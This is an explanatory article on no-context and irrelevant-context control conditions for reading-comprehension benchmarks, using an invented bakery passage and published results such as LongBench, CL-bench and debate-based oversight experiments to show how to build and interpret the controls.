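# No-context and irrelevant-context controls for reading benchmarks

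## Reading benchmarks and the two control conditions

A reading benchmark is a fixed set of texts, questions and correct answers for measuring how well a language model answers questions about a text. The model's score, or accuracy, is the share of questions it gets right. Researchers call the task machine reading comprehension, and the survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) defines it as a function A = F(C, Q), where the model must produce the answer A from a context C and a question Q. Most papers call the text the "context". School testing uses the older, clearer word "passage", which can mean anything from one paragraph to a whole book.

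The function has two inputs, and people who read a benchmark score usually assume that both matter. They take a correct answer as evidence that the model used the passage. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) call it a fundamental assumption of reading exams that a candidate must read and understand the passage to answer any of the questions. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) had already qualified this assumption with the word "presumably" in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*.

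Models can often answer reading benchmark questions without the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on RACE, a benchmark of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils, with the passages removed. The models lost 43% of their accuracy on average but still got about half the questions right, compared with a quarter for blind guessing among four options. Newer benchmarks can reduce this problem without eliminating it. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, reports that 190 of its 1,604 questions (11.8%) were answered correctly by at least two of three models that had no access to the files.

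Researchers check the assumption with two controls. In the no-context condition, also called closed-book or question-only testing, the model gets the question without the passage. In the irrelevant-context condition, it gets the question with a different passage that neither contains nor implies the answer. The normal test, with the question's original passage, is the full-context condition. The context gain is full-context accuracy minus accuracy in one of the controls. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) call the no-context version "text informativity" and use it to judge individual exam questions.

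### Answer formats

The answer format determines the score a model can get by guessing, so it affects how to interpret any control. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, illustrates the formats with the one-sentence passage "Einstein was born in 1879."

A multiple-choice question comes with options, such as 1879 and 1880 for "When was Einstein born?" This format lets the question writer ask about things the text only implies, and marking is trivial, but good wrong options are hard to write. The chance level, or the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25% with four options.

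In the text-span format, the model must select the part of the passage that answers the question, here "1879". SQuAD, a large set of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, uses this format. Scoring is again fairly easy, but the format suits only questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. It also makes the no-context control awkward, because without the passage the model has no text to select from.

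A free-answer format allows any question, but someone has to decide which answers count as correct, such as "1879", "in 1879" or "he was born in the late 1870s". Chance accuracy is close to zero.

Some benchmarks instead use a closed set of labels, most often yes and no ("Was Einstein born in 1880?"). Random guessing then scores 50%, but that is the wrong comparison if one label is more common. If 60% of the answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%. The accuracy from always giving the most frequent label is called the majority baseline.

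### One item in three conditions

Here is an invented passage.

> Ines runs the only bakery in Orla, a village 2,400 metres up. Water boils at a lower temperature at that height, so her boiled eggs need a few extra minutes and the guests complain. On Thursday the supply van broke down on the pass. Ines baked flatbread all morning and put a card in the window: "Our bread is resting today."

The question is: What did Ines do when the supply van failed to arrive?

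- A. She closed the shop early.
- B. She baked flatbread.
- C. She borrowed yeast from a neighbour.
- D. She drove to the valley herself.

In the full-context condition, the model receives the passage, the question and the options. The last two sentences of the passage show that the answer is B.

In the no-context condition, the model receives only the question and the four options. All four are things a baker might do, and nothing in the wording favours any of them, so a model that has to choose should answer correctly about a quarter of the time.

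In the irrelevant-context condition the question and options stay as they are, and a different text stands above them:

> The harbour museum in Tessel opened a new wing in April. Visitors can walk through the hull of a fishing boat from 1911 and try the rope machine on the upper floor. School groups enter free on weekdays.

The passage about the museum doesn't help answer the question about Ines. A careful reader would reply that the text does not give the answer, and if the test doesn't allow that reply, the expected accuracy is again 25%. On a single item, a lucky guess looks the same as an informed answer, so the comparison needs enough questions for luck to average out.

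### Routes around the passage

A model can arrive at the correct answer without the passage in five ways.

- It can guess, and with four options it will be right a quarter of the time.
- It can exploit clues in the question or the options, as with the exam question "Mina's sister's name is", where Liusie and colleagues point out that a reader can strike out the boys' names unread.
- It can infer what the missing text was about, much as the secondary-school students did whom Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked to work without passages, and who pieced together a passage's theme from its whole set of questions.
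- It can draw on general knowledge that it picked up in training, which the literature calls parametric knowledge.
- It can remember the passage or the test item itself, because the benchmark's texts, questions or answers were in its training data (contamination).

Small changes to the bakery item would let a model answer it without the passage. Suppose the passage mentioned that the yeast was on the van, and the question were "Why did Ines bake flatbread?" with "She had no yeast" among the options. Anyone who bakes could answer that without reading the passage. If the correct option tended to be the longest throughout the benchmark, that would be an artifact, an unintended regularity in the data that helps to predict the answer. A model could use it without seeing the question. Researchers look for such artifacts with a choices-only condition, in which the model gets only the options. Eltahir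 and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given only the options beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 settings. Any score obtained with part of the normal input withheld, whether choices-only or no-context, is a partial-input baseline.

Liusie and colleagues trained a model on exam questions without the passages, then gave three graduate volunteers the 100 questions on which it was most confident and the 100 on which it was least confident, also without passages. The volunteers got 92% of the first set right and 32% of the second, which is not far above chance. On the questions where it was most confident, the model was mostly using information that any well-informed adult could also use.

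### Questions about the world and questions about the passage

The bakery passage could also be used to ask why boiled eggs take longer to cook high in the mountains. The passage gives the answer, but a reader who remembers school physics could answer without it. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) distinguishes datasets whose questions concern general knowledge that the passage happens to supply ("Who is the current president?") from datasets whose questions concern the passage itself ("What did the narrator mean by"). The question of what Ines meant by the card in her window is of the second kind, and it barely makes sense without the passage.

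Removing the text ought to affect the two kinds differently. For an ideal reader who knows some physics, has never seen the passage and must always choose one of four well-written options, the expected accuracies are these:

| Question | Full context | No context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Ines do when the van failed to arrive? | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Why do boiled eggs take longer high in the mountains? | 100% | 100% | 100% |

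If there is a fault in a perfect no-context score on the egg question, it is in counting the question as evidence of reading, not in the model. Shaier and colleagues want models to answer such questions. They define "known knowledge" as the questions a given model answers correctly without context, and they expect a good model to keep answering them correctly when it is given an irrelevant passage.

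Real test items support part of this. In Säuberli and Clematide's study of simplified German news articles for language learners, the items people guessed most easily asked about well-known events. The items that were hard to guess asked what the text said about something, so every option could have been true. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports a case using SQuAD questions on a passage about Super Bowl 50, the 2016 American football final. A model without the passage answered several correctly because the game is so well known, though it added some wrong details.

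But the sorting predicts scores less well than one would expect. On RACE++, an extended version of RACE, the model that Liusie and colleagues trained without passages scored 57%, against a chance level of 25%. Shaier and colleagues place RACE among the datasets about the passage and hold that a model which answers such questions without context does so "by mere chance", which cannot be right for RACE. They count SQuAD as general knowledge, yet they found that GPT-4 answered only 8.7% of its questions without the passage. Much of this reversal probably comes from the answer format. With four options, guessing earns a quarter of the marks and the options themselves provide clues, whereas the SQuAD answers had to match the stored wording exactly. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and newer ones may know more of the answers.

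The distinction still helps diagnose why a model does well without the text. If the questions are about the world, the obvious explanation is knowledge. If they are about a story made up for the test, the answers are not facts about the world, so the more likely explanations are clues, inference or contamination.

### What each control can detect

The no-context score can reflect all five routes, since none of them needs the passage. It measures their combined effect, so a score of 57% may come from knowledge, clues, leaked answers, or a mixture. Only the share due to guessing can be calculated.

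The no-context control removes the information in the text, but it also changes the usual format of the input. A model may refuse to answer, or answer worse, simply because the prompt lacks the usual text. The irrelevant-context control keeps the format by substituting a text about something else. If accuracy is the same in both controls, the change in format probably didn't lower it.

An irrelevant passage can itself mislead a model. Shaier and colleagues ask that a model give the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with none. Longformer, one of the models they tested, did so for only 53.5% of the medical exam questions it had answered correctly without context. If an irrelevant passage lowers a model's score below its no-context score, measuring the context gain from that lower score overstates how much the right passage helps. The difference between the two control scores can also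 indicate how much the irrelevant passage distracts the model.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who report these controls often conflate three claims: that the question needs the passage, that this model used the passage, and that the task tests comprehension.

Whether a question needs the passage depends on the question and on who is answering. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, a study of an international school reading test, uses "passage dependence" for the principle that nobody should be able to answer correctly before engaging with the text. A passage-dependent question is one that cannot be answered reliably without its passage. If one model repeatedly answers a question correctly in the no-context condition, more often than guessing would allow, the question is not passage-dependent for readers with at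 least that model's knowledge. A model's failure is only weak evidence of passage dependence, since a model with more knowledge may succeed.

Whether a model used the passage is a separate question from whether it needed the passage. A model may take the reason for the slow eggs from the passage even though it already knew the physics. It may also guess correctly about Ines's flatbread with the passage in front of it. Full-context accuracy cannot show whether the model used the passage. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the passage but score 0.10 and 0.50 without it. The passage added 0.50 for the first system and 0.10 for the second. Xia treats such differences as evidence about behaviour over a set of questions, and does not claim that they identify the computation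 behind any individual answer.

The claim about comprehension is about what the benchmark measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the psychologists' term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about an ability. They distinguish the phenomenon (here, reading comprehension), the task (four-option questions on short passages), the metric (share correct) and the claim someone makes based on the result. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

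Säuberli and Clematide suggest that a large gain from the text indicates that an item measures comprehension of it. The bakery item is a counterexample. B is the only option whose main words occur in the passage, so a program that counts shared words would choose it every time and would drop to chance in both controls. The program's context gain would be as large as a perfect reader's. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I. Measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A, and more ambitious inferences need evidence for more assumptions. Inferring comprehension is very ambitious under Burges's 2013 definition, which *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) adopts. By that definition, a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer, to the satisfaction of native speakers,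 any question about the passage that most of them could answer correctly, and this includes the flatbread question.

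## Building the no-context condition

To build this control, a researcher removes the passage and keeps everything else in the test the same. Keeping the rest the same is harder, because the instructions usually mention the passage and so do some questions. A model that declines to answer because the passage is missing scores lower than its knowledge warrants.

### The procedure

The starting point is the exact prompt that produced the full-context score.

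1. Delete the passage and everything taken from it, such as its title, section headings, highlighted evidence, and earlier turns of a conversation that quote it.
2. Reword instructions that refer to the passage. "Read the text and answer" becomes "Answer". An instruction to use only the text has to go, because a model that obeys it can only decline.
3. Keep the question and the options word for word, with the options in the same order.
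4. Keep the decoding settings, which govern how the model generates its response: the temperature (the amount of randomness), the limit on output length and the number of runs per question.
5. Keep the scorer, whether it is a program, a person or another model.
6. Switch off web search, file access and memory of earlier conversations.
7. Log each response as correct, wrong, declined or invalid.

For the bakery question, the two inputs look like this:

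| Part of the test | Full context | No context |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the passage and answer the question. If you are unsure, choose the most likely option. Reply with one letter. | Answer the question. If you are unsure, choose the most likely option. Reply with one letter. |
| Passage | The text about Ines | Nothing, not even an empty field labelled "Passage" |
| Question and options | What did Ines do when the supply van failed to arrive? A to D | The same |
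| Decoding settings and scorer | Fixed in advance | The same |
| Search, files, memory | Off | Off |

Both prompts include the instruction to choose the most likely option, although a model that has the passage will seldom need it. If only the no-context prompt included it, the difference in scores could reflect the instruction as well as the missing passage.

When a benchmark consists of conversations, it is easy to delete a document but leave some of its content in the prompt. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a set of tasks that require a model to learn something new from a document. In CL-bench, 51.1% of the tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. A transcript of the earlier turns could therefore contain much of the deleted document's content.

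Giving the model web search can also undo the removal of the documents, because the control then measures what the model can find as well as what it already knows. In *From Crawled to Published*, which proposes a new way to serve web content to AI systems, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-5-mini on the same questions without the benchmark's documents, once from memory and once with live web search. On KILT-HotpotQA, whose questions each combine facts from two Wikipedia pages, accuracy was 67% from memory and 83% with search. On BrowseComp+, a set of obscure multi-clue puzzles, it was 0% from memory and 39% with search. The prompts also differed between the two runs, but wording can hardly explain a 39-point gain.

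### Forcing a guess or allowing the model to decline

Chen and colleagues also ran their memory-only test with two different prompts, and the results differed sharply. For the "no-guess" run, they left the document field empty and kept the usual instructions, which told the model to answer only from the context, not from its own knowledge, and to reply "Not enough context" if the information was missing. For the "best-guess" run, they told the model to answer from its own knowledge, or reply "I don't know" otherwise. The same scorer marked both runs. LOONG, in the table below, is a set of questions about company financial filings.

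| Question set | No-guess | Best-guess | Full system with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-HotpotQA | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| LOONG, single facts | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, mostly comparisons between companies | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| BrowseComp+ | 0% | 0% | 79% |

A researcher who ran only the first version would conclude that all four sets depend completely on their documents. That would be badly wrong for KILT-HotpotQA, where the documents would appear to add 86 points, but the gain measured in the second run was 19. The zeros in the first column show that gpt-5-mini followed its instructions, which is useful to know when deploying the system, but they don't show what the model knew.

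The second column is probably too low as well. Chen and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what the model could answer from memory and say the model was instructed to always guess, but the prompt also allows "I don't know" as an answer. The LOONG comparisons suggest that the model used that option. A typical question is which of several named companies had the highest revenue or a similar figure, and the median question draws on three filings. Picking one of three names at random would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 6% is hard to explain unless the model mostly declined to answer.

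The measured context gain depends on whether the no-context prompt lets the model decline to answer. Suppose a model can answer 85 of 100 four-option questions with the passage and knows the answers to 20 of them without it. If it must always choose, it gets those 20 right and guesses about a quarter of the other 80 correctly, for a score of 40. If it may decline and does so whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 20. If the prompt still includes the old instruction to use only the passage, the model declines every question and scores 0. The context gain is then 45, 65 or 85 points for the same model and questions. The option to decline widens the gain because it lowers the no-context score, while a model that has the passage rarely needs to decline.

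The main control should require the model to guess. Guessing adds some lucky hits, but a researcher can estimate those and subtract them (chance correction), while correct answers that the model could have given but withheld can't be recovered. Requiring a guess is even easier to justify for free-form answers, because a wrong guess scores the same as a refusal and luck adds almost nothing to the score. A second run that lets the model decline takes little extra work and separates the answers it gives when declining is allowed from those it gives only when forced.

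Some models decline to answer or give an unusable response even when the prompt demands a letter. This may have happened in *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 503 four-option questions on documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. Two of the five models tested without the documents each scored 6.1% on the questions about tables and knowledge graphs, or 2 right out of 33. A model that simply didn't know the answers would get about eight right by guessing. The paper doesn't explain the low scores. Wrong options that look more plausible than the right one could cause them, but refusals and invalid responses seem more likely.

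There are two ways to handle unusable responses. One is to restrict the model's output to the four answer letters, or to compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The other is to give each unusable response 25% credit, the expected score of a random guess. LongBench v2 includes such a "compensated" score for its main results, and the same adjustment makes sense for the control. Either way, the number of unusable responses should be reported next to the score.

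### Whether to allow reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the no-context condition, this could help them rule out implausible options or combine hints from the question, but it could also lead them to focus on the missing text and decline to answer. The sensible default is to allow the same amount of reasoning as in the full-context run. If the no-context run allowed less, the difference in scores could include the effect of the extra reasoning as well as that of the passage.

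Published scores don't always allow a comparison with the same model and reasoning setting in both conditions. In LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues compare the no-document scores with scores from models that had the document and answered directly, so the no-document scores presumably come from direct answers too. Their best overall result, 57.7%, came from o1-preview, which reasons at length and was not among the five models they tested without documents. Subtracting the highest no-document score, GPT-4o's 33.1%, from 57.7% would mix the effect of the document with the effects of a different model and its reasoning. Dou and colleagues avoided this problem on CL-bench by running GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort in both conditions.

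### Prompting a model or training one

The controls described so far prompt a model without further training. The alternative is to train a model on the benchmark's questions with the passages removed and then test it on unseen questions, which is how Liusie and colleagues obtained their 57% on RACE++. Training lets a model learn the artifacts of the particular dataset. A prompted model is less likely to rely on those artifacts, but it may have far more world knowledge.

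The choice of model for the control depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model's 80% score reflects use of the passages, the right control is the same model with the same prompt, without the passages. A separately trained model might use clues that the first one doesn't, or lack facts that the first one learned in training.

A near-chance score from prompting is only weak evidence that a benchmark's questions cannot be answered without the passages, because prompting gives the model no chance to learn the dataset's artifacts. It is worth also training a model without the passages, but this requires many questions separate from the test set, which a benchmark of 503 carefully written items doesn't have. Training on the test questions themselves would only teach the model the answers.

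### Questions that make no sense alone

Removing the passage makes some questions incomplete. "What does the word in line 12 mean?" refers to a text that is no longer there, whereas "What did Ines do when the supply van failed to arrive?" is a complete question even for someone who has never heard of Ines.

The least intrusive way to handle questions that refer to the missing passage is to leave them unchanged and say in the instruction, for both conditions, that some questions may refer to a text the model cannot see. The model can still guess on multiple-choice questions, and a question that makes no sense without its passage does legitimately depend on it. With free-form answers, the unclear reference may also lead the model to decline, so these questions are worth counting separately.

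Rewording makes the questions readable but can add information. Chen and colleagues had to reword many LOONG questions, which asked for comparisons among "the documents above" without naming a company. They used a fixed rule that put a list of the candidate companies before the question. The reworded questions make sense without the filings, but each open question becomes a choice among a few names. In the bakery item, even a small addition, as in "What did Ines, the village baker, do when the supply van failed to arrive?", would strongly suggest the flatbread. If rewording is unavoidable, the full-context test has to be rerun with the new wording.

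A third option is to drop the questions that aren't self-contained. The remaining questions are probably easier to answer from general knowledge, so the control score may rise. Anyone who drops questions should drop them from both conditions and report how many were dropped.

### Results on long-document benchmarks

The control has become fairly common in benchmarks built on long documents, because a model may have read the documents in training. In *LongBench*, an early example, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) withheld the texts from three models on eight question-answering datasets. They scored free answers by their overlap with a reference answer, which gives partial credit for shared words. For each model and dataset, they reported the context gain as Δ, the normal score minus the score without the text. They proposed Δ as an indicator of how well a model understands long texts.

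On Chinese questions that the LongBench team commissioned, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 61.2 with the text and 10.9 without it, a difference (Δ) of 50.3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which draws on Wikipedia, it scored 37.7 and 28.9, a Δ of 8.8. The team attributes the smaller difference to Wikipedia being a common source of training data. This explanation fits a later result from Chen and colleagues, in which a newer model answered two thirds of the Wikipedia questions from memory.

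A small Δ can mean either that the questions don't need the passage or that the model failed to use it. On HotpotQA, the third Wikipedia-based set, Llama2-7B scored 25.4 with the text and 25.5 without it, a Δ of −0.1, while GPT-3.5 gained 19.9 points from the text on the same questions. Much of the evidence probably never reached the Llama model, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The texts averaged over 9,000 words, and the test procedure cut out the middle of anything too long.

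LongBench v2 switched to multiple choice. These are its overall scores:

| Model | With document | Without document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 30.2% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 33.1% |

The paper describes most of the no-document scores, at 25% to 30%, as comparable to random guessing, which is fair for the first three models. About 30% of the correct answers are option C, so a model that always chose C would match Qwen's score. But GPT-4o scored 33.1%, about 40 more correct answers than the 126 expected from blind guessing, which is too many to explain by luck. On questions about a single document, it scored 40.0% without the document and 48.6% with it. Bai and colleagues suggest that models may have seen some of the documents, novels and code in training. Newer models could score higher than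 33.1% without the documents.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the *MGAL* benchmark from United Nations reports in six languages. They withheld the reports for one task, in which each question asks about a detail from a single paragraph, and average accuracy over 12 models fell from 0.73 to 0.31. The models still knew well-known public facts, such as the 2030 date for malaria targets, but failed on details particular to a report. For example, when a question asked what year a guidance initiative began, one answer was the better-known "2030 Agenda" instead of 2016.

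Li and colleagues conclude that the models' performance depends largely on the reports, and the 42-point drop supports this. It is harder to tell how much the models could answer from prior knowledge, because the paper describes the answers as words taken from the text in one place and the evaluation as multiple choice in another. The no-context score of 0.31 would be a little above chance with four options, but with free answers it would mean that the models could answer almost a third of the questions without the reports.

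CL-bench was designed to make prior knowledge useless. Experts prepared its documents by inventing material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altering real facts and definitions, or using obscure or very recent sources. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of all 1,899 tasks with the documents and 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks without them.

### Why 30% and 1% are not comparable

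The no-context scores on CL-bench (about 1%) and LongBench v2 (about 30%) are not directly comparable. Guessing would score 25% on LongBench v2, where each question has four options, but close to zero on CL-bench, where a model has to write a full solution. The nine CL-bench tasks that GPT-5.1 solved without documents are therefore real successes, while most or all of the 30% on LongBench v2 may come from guessing.

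The marking rule pulls in the other direction. Dou and colleagues attached an average of 16.6 rubrics to each task, which are yes-or-no requirements on the solution, and they counted a task as solved only if the response met every one. Partial knowledge disappears under this rule. Suppose a model had a 75% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them would be

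0.75^16.6 ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8%, close to the score GPT-5.1 got without documents. A 92% chance per requirement would give 25%, close to its score with them. These are not estimates of what GPT-5.1 did. Requirements are not independent, since one misunderstanding can violate several at once. But the calculation shows that 0.9% is compatible with a model that gets a good deal right without the document, especially as some requirements concern format, which a model may be able to satisfy without the document's subject matter. To find out, one would compare the share of individual requirements met in the two conditions.

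A refusal on the grounds that the document is missing counts as a failure, just as a wrong solution does, and the 0.9% figure does not separate the two.

### The judge who has not read the story

Research on AI oversight also uses the no-context condition, to study how a person or a weaker model can check answers from a system that knows more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two expert models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Testing debate requires a judge who lacks information that the debaters have, and researchers can easily create this gap by withholding a passage from the judge. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this arrangement, mainly with human debaters, on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long texts.

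In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the best wrong one. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. The baseline was a no-context condition in which a "naive" judge saw only the question and the two answers. The naive judge's prompt allowed reasoning and forced a choice, so the chance level was 50%.

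| What the judge saw besides the question and answers | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (naive judge) | 48% | 60% |
| One expert, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer | 54% | 78% |
| A debate between two experts | 76% | 88% |
| The story | 92.5% | not tested |

The naive score is the baseline for measuring how much the experts help a judge. The model judges' naive score was 48%, which is about chance. Debate raised their accuracy by about 28 points, out of the roughly 44 that separate the naive judge from one who has read the story. Human judges scored 60% with only the question and two answers, so measuring from the theoretical 50% would have put debate's gain for them at 38 points instead of 28. Khan and colleagues also used the naive judge to check whether the stories or questions had leaked into the judge models' training data, and the 48% score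 gives no sign that they had. Both the baseline and the leakage check depend on the particular judge. A newer model might remember some of the stories, which are freely available from Project Gutenberg, so each new judge needs its own no-context run.

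## Building the irrelevant-context condition

To build this control, a researcher replaces each passage with an irrelevant one and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Unlike the no-context control, this keeps the instruction to read the passage and the prompt's layout and approximate length. The swap does more than remove the evidence, because the new passage has content of its own that can lower or raise the score.

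### What an ideal model would do

An irrelevant passage carries no information about the answer, so it gives a model no reason to change its answer. That is why Shaier and colleagues expect the same answer with such a passage as with none, even from a model that doesn't know the right one. It should either call the question unanswerable or, when it has to choose, choose the same wrong answer as before. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, write a similar requirement as an equation, which they use as a training target:

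M′(c + q) = M(q) if c is irrelevant.

M(q) is the original model's answer to question q alone, and M′(c + q) is the retrained model's answer when context c precedes the question.

Shaier and colleagues tested how often models give the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with no passage. They replaced each passage with a random one from the same dataset, five times per question. On the science questions of SciQ, the language model BERT kept 82.8% of the answers it had got right without a passage and 73.8% of those it had got wrong. On medical exam questions, the model ALBERT kept only 38.8% and 34.8%, respectively.

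These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answers would score well. Guessing also explains part of the inconsistency. ALBERT answered 22.7% of the medical questions correctly without a passage, slightly below chance for four options. Most of its "known" answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and there is little reason to expect a guess to stay the same when the prompt changes.

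### Why the score can fall below the no-context score

The biggest drops come from the instruction. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 factual questions, with 147 runs per condition:

| Condition | Instruction | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages on the question | Answer only from the context | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passage | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
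| Three true but off-topic passages | Answer only from the context | 0% | 100% |

The model could answer most of the questions without a passage, but when given off-topic passages it followed the instruction and replied every time that it didn't have enough information. Its context gain is therefore −6 points against the no-context control and +78 against the irrelevant-context control. Neither number is much use as a measure of reading. The second mostly measures instruction-following, as do the zeros that gpt-5-mini scored when it was instructed to use only an empty document field.

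An irrelevant text can also weaken an answer without any such instruction. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 7,247 facts for which their model preferred the right answer to a similar wrong one when it saw only the question. They then put background text before the question, after deleting every sentence that contained the answer. For 2,212 of the facts (31%), this text reduced the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by an average of at least 0.5, an effect they call "drag". The odds of the right answer over the wrong one therefore fell by a factor of at least 1.6, which is enough to change some answers but not all.

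Length matters too, even if the text contains no information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the description of a problem and the question about it, using first essays and then blank spaces. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, and the only change was the greater distance between the two parts.

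One of their tests, the four-option knowledge exam MMLU, comes close to an irrelevant-context condition, because models answer it mainly from what they learned in training. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3-8B fell from 62.8% to 41.7% and Mistral-7B from 53.8% to 42.0%. Llama lost 11 points with only 3,750 masked tokens. GPT-4o lost only one point with 30,000 blank tokens, but this was the milder of the two tests of length. Newer models may lose even less, but a researcher can't assume that without testing them.

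The main reason to match the replacements to the original passages in length is that a mismatch can distort the context gain. Suppose the originals run to 8,000 tokens and the replacements to 500. If longer inputs hurt the model's performance, the full-context score drops but the control score hardly changes, so the context gain comes out too small. Replacements that are too long make it come out too large.

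### Why the score can rise above it

A model may score higher with an irrelevant passage than with none because it declines to answer unless it is given a passage. In that case, the irrelevant-context score is the better estimate of what the model can answer without the original passage. The score may also be higher because the replacement text helps with the question, which is a problem for the control.

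Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, built 150 four-option questions on Bangladeshi law, each depending on one section of an act. They tested small models with no law, with five sections including the right one, and with five sections in which the right one was replaced by another from the same act. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four orders of the options, so guessing would score 0.4%.

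| Model | No law | Five sections, right one absent | Five sections, right one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% | 64.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 69.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% | 79.3% | 94.0% |

Four of the six models scored higher with the wrong sections than with none. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored about 19 points higher with the correct sections than with none, but only 8 points higher than with the wrong sections, so more than half of its apparent gain came from text that lacked the governing rule.

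There are two likely explanations. Sections of one act share vocabulary and definitions, which may be enough to rule out an option. The text may also make a model's choice depend less on the order of the options, an effect Mahadi and colleagues found when they supplied the right law. Under their strict scoring rule, a more consistent model gets more questions right even if it has learned nothing new.

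Length-matched irrelevant legal text affected scores on 199 bar exam questions differently in English and Bangla. In English, all six models scored 1 to 5 points lower than with no text. In Bangla, four scored 2 to 4 points higher, one scored lower and one stayed the same. Four points is only eight questions, so some of this is probably noise. Still, it would be unwise to assume that irrelevant text always lowers scores.

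*The Powerless Noise* (2026) reports that adding random documents to a prompt raised the accuracy of two older models, Llama 2 and MPT, when the document with the answer was right next to the question. Distracting documents lowered accuracy wherever the answer appeared. These are not control scores, because the evidence was still in the prompt, but they show that the kind of irrelevant text matters as well as the amount.

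### Choosing the replacement text

Researchers have used five kinds of replacement, which differ in how much of the original they preserve.

| Replacement | What it holds constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The passage of another question | Layout and style; length if matched | The model can easily tell that the text is off the point |
| A passage on the same topic | Also the subject and much of the vocabulary | It may answer the question by accident, or point to a wrong option |
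| The original with the answer sentence masked | Nearly every word | The remaining sentences may imply the answer |
| Random words | Length, and perhaps vocabulary | The input no longer resembles a text |
| Distractor documents without the answer-bearing one | The layout of a multi-document task | The documents may contain part of the answer |

A passage with altered facts doesn't belong in the table, because it supplies a wrong answer instead of none.

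Li, Rawat and colleagues call the first kind "easy" irrelevant text and the second kind "hard". They define a text as irrelevant if it does not logically entail an answer to the question, even if it discusses the same people and events. One of their examples pairs the question "How has British art survived in Normandy?" with a passage about Norman art in Britain, which survives mainly as stonework and metalwork. A pretrained T5 model copied this fact about Norman art and answered that British art had survived as stonework and metalwork.

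To measure how often this happens, they used questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from a passage on the same topic. A model passed if fewer than half of the words in its reply came from the passage. They found that irrelevant text interfered strongly with the models, especially when it was on the same topic as the question. Robustness did not clearly improve from the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM to the 540-billion-parameter one. These models date from 2022, and same-topic text may not always be harder than random text. Shaier and colleagues cite another group that found random passages more challenging in some settings.

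Easy text is the better choice for the main control because it keeps the format and length of the prompt while adding little that bears on the question. A second run with hard text is useful for testing how readily the model takes an answer from a text that only looks relevant. The hard-text score is difficult to interpret as a baseline because it can fall below chance. Suppose the replacement for the bakery passage is about another baker, who borrowed yeast from a neighbour when a delivery failed. The new passage isn't about Ines, but it makes option C tempting. A model that always chose the wrong option suggested by the replacement text would score 0%, instead of the 25% expected by chance.

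Masking is less precise than it looks, because evidence is seldom confined to one sentence. If a researcher masks "Ines baked flatbread all morning" in the bakery passage, the broken-down van and the card saying "Our bread is resting today" remain. Some readers would work out that she baked something that doesn't rise, and others would conclude that she closed early. The remaining text affects the answer, so the masked passage isn't irrelevant.

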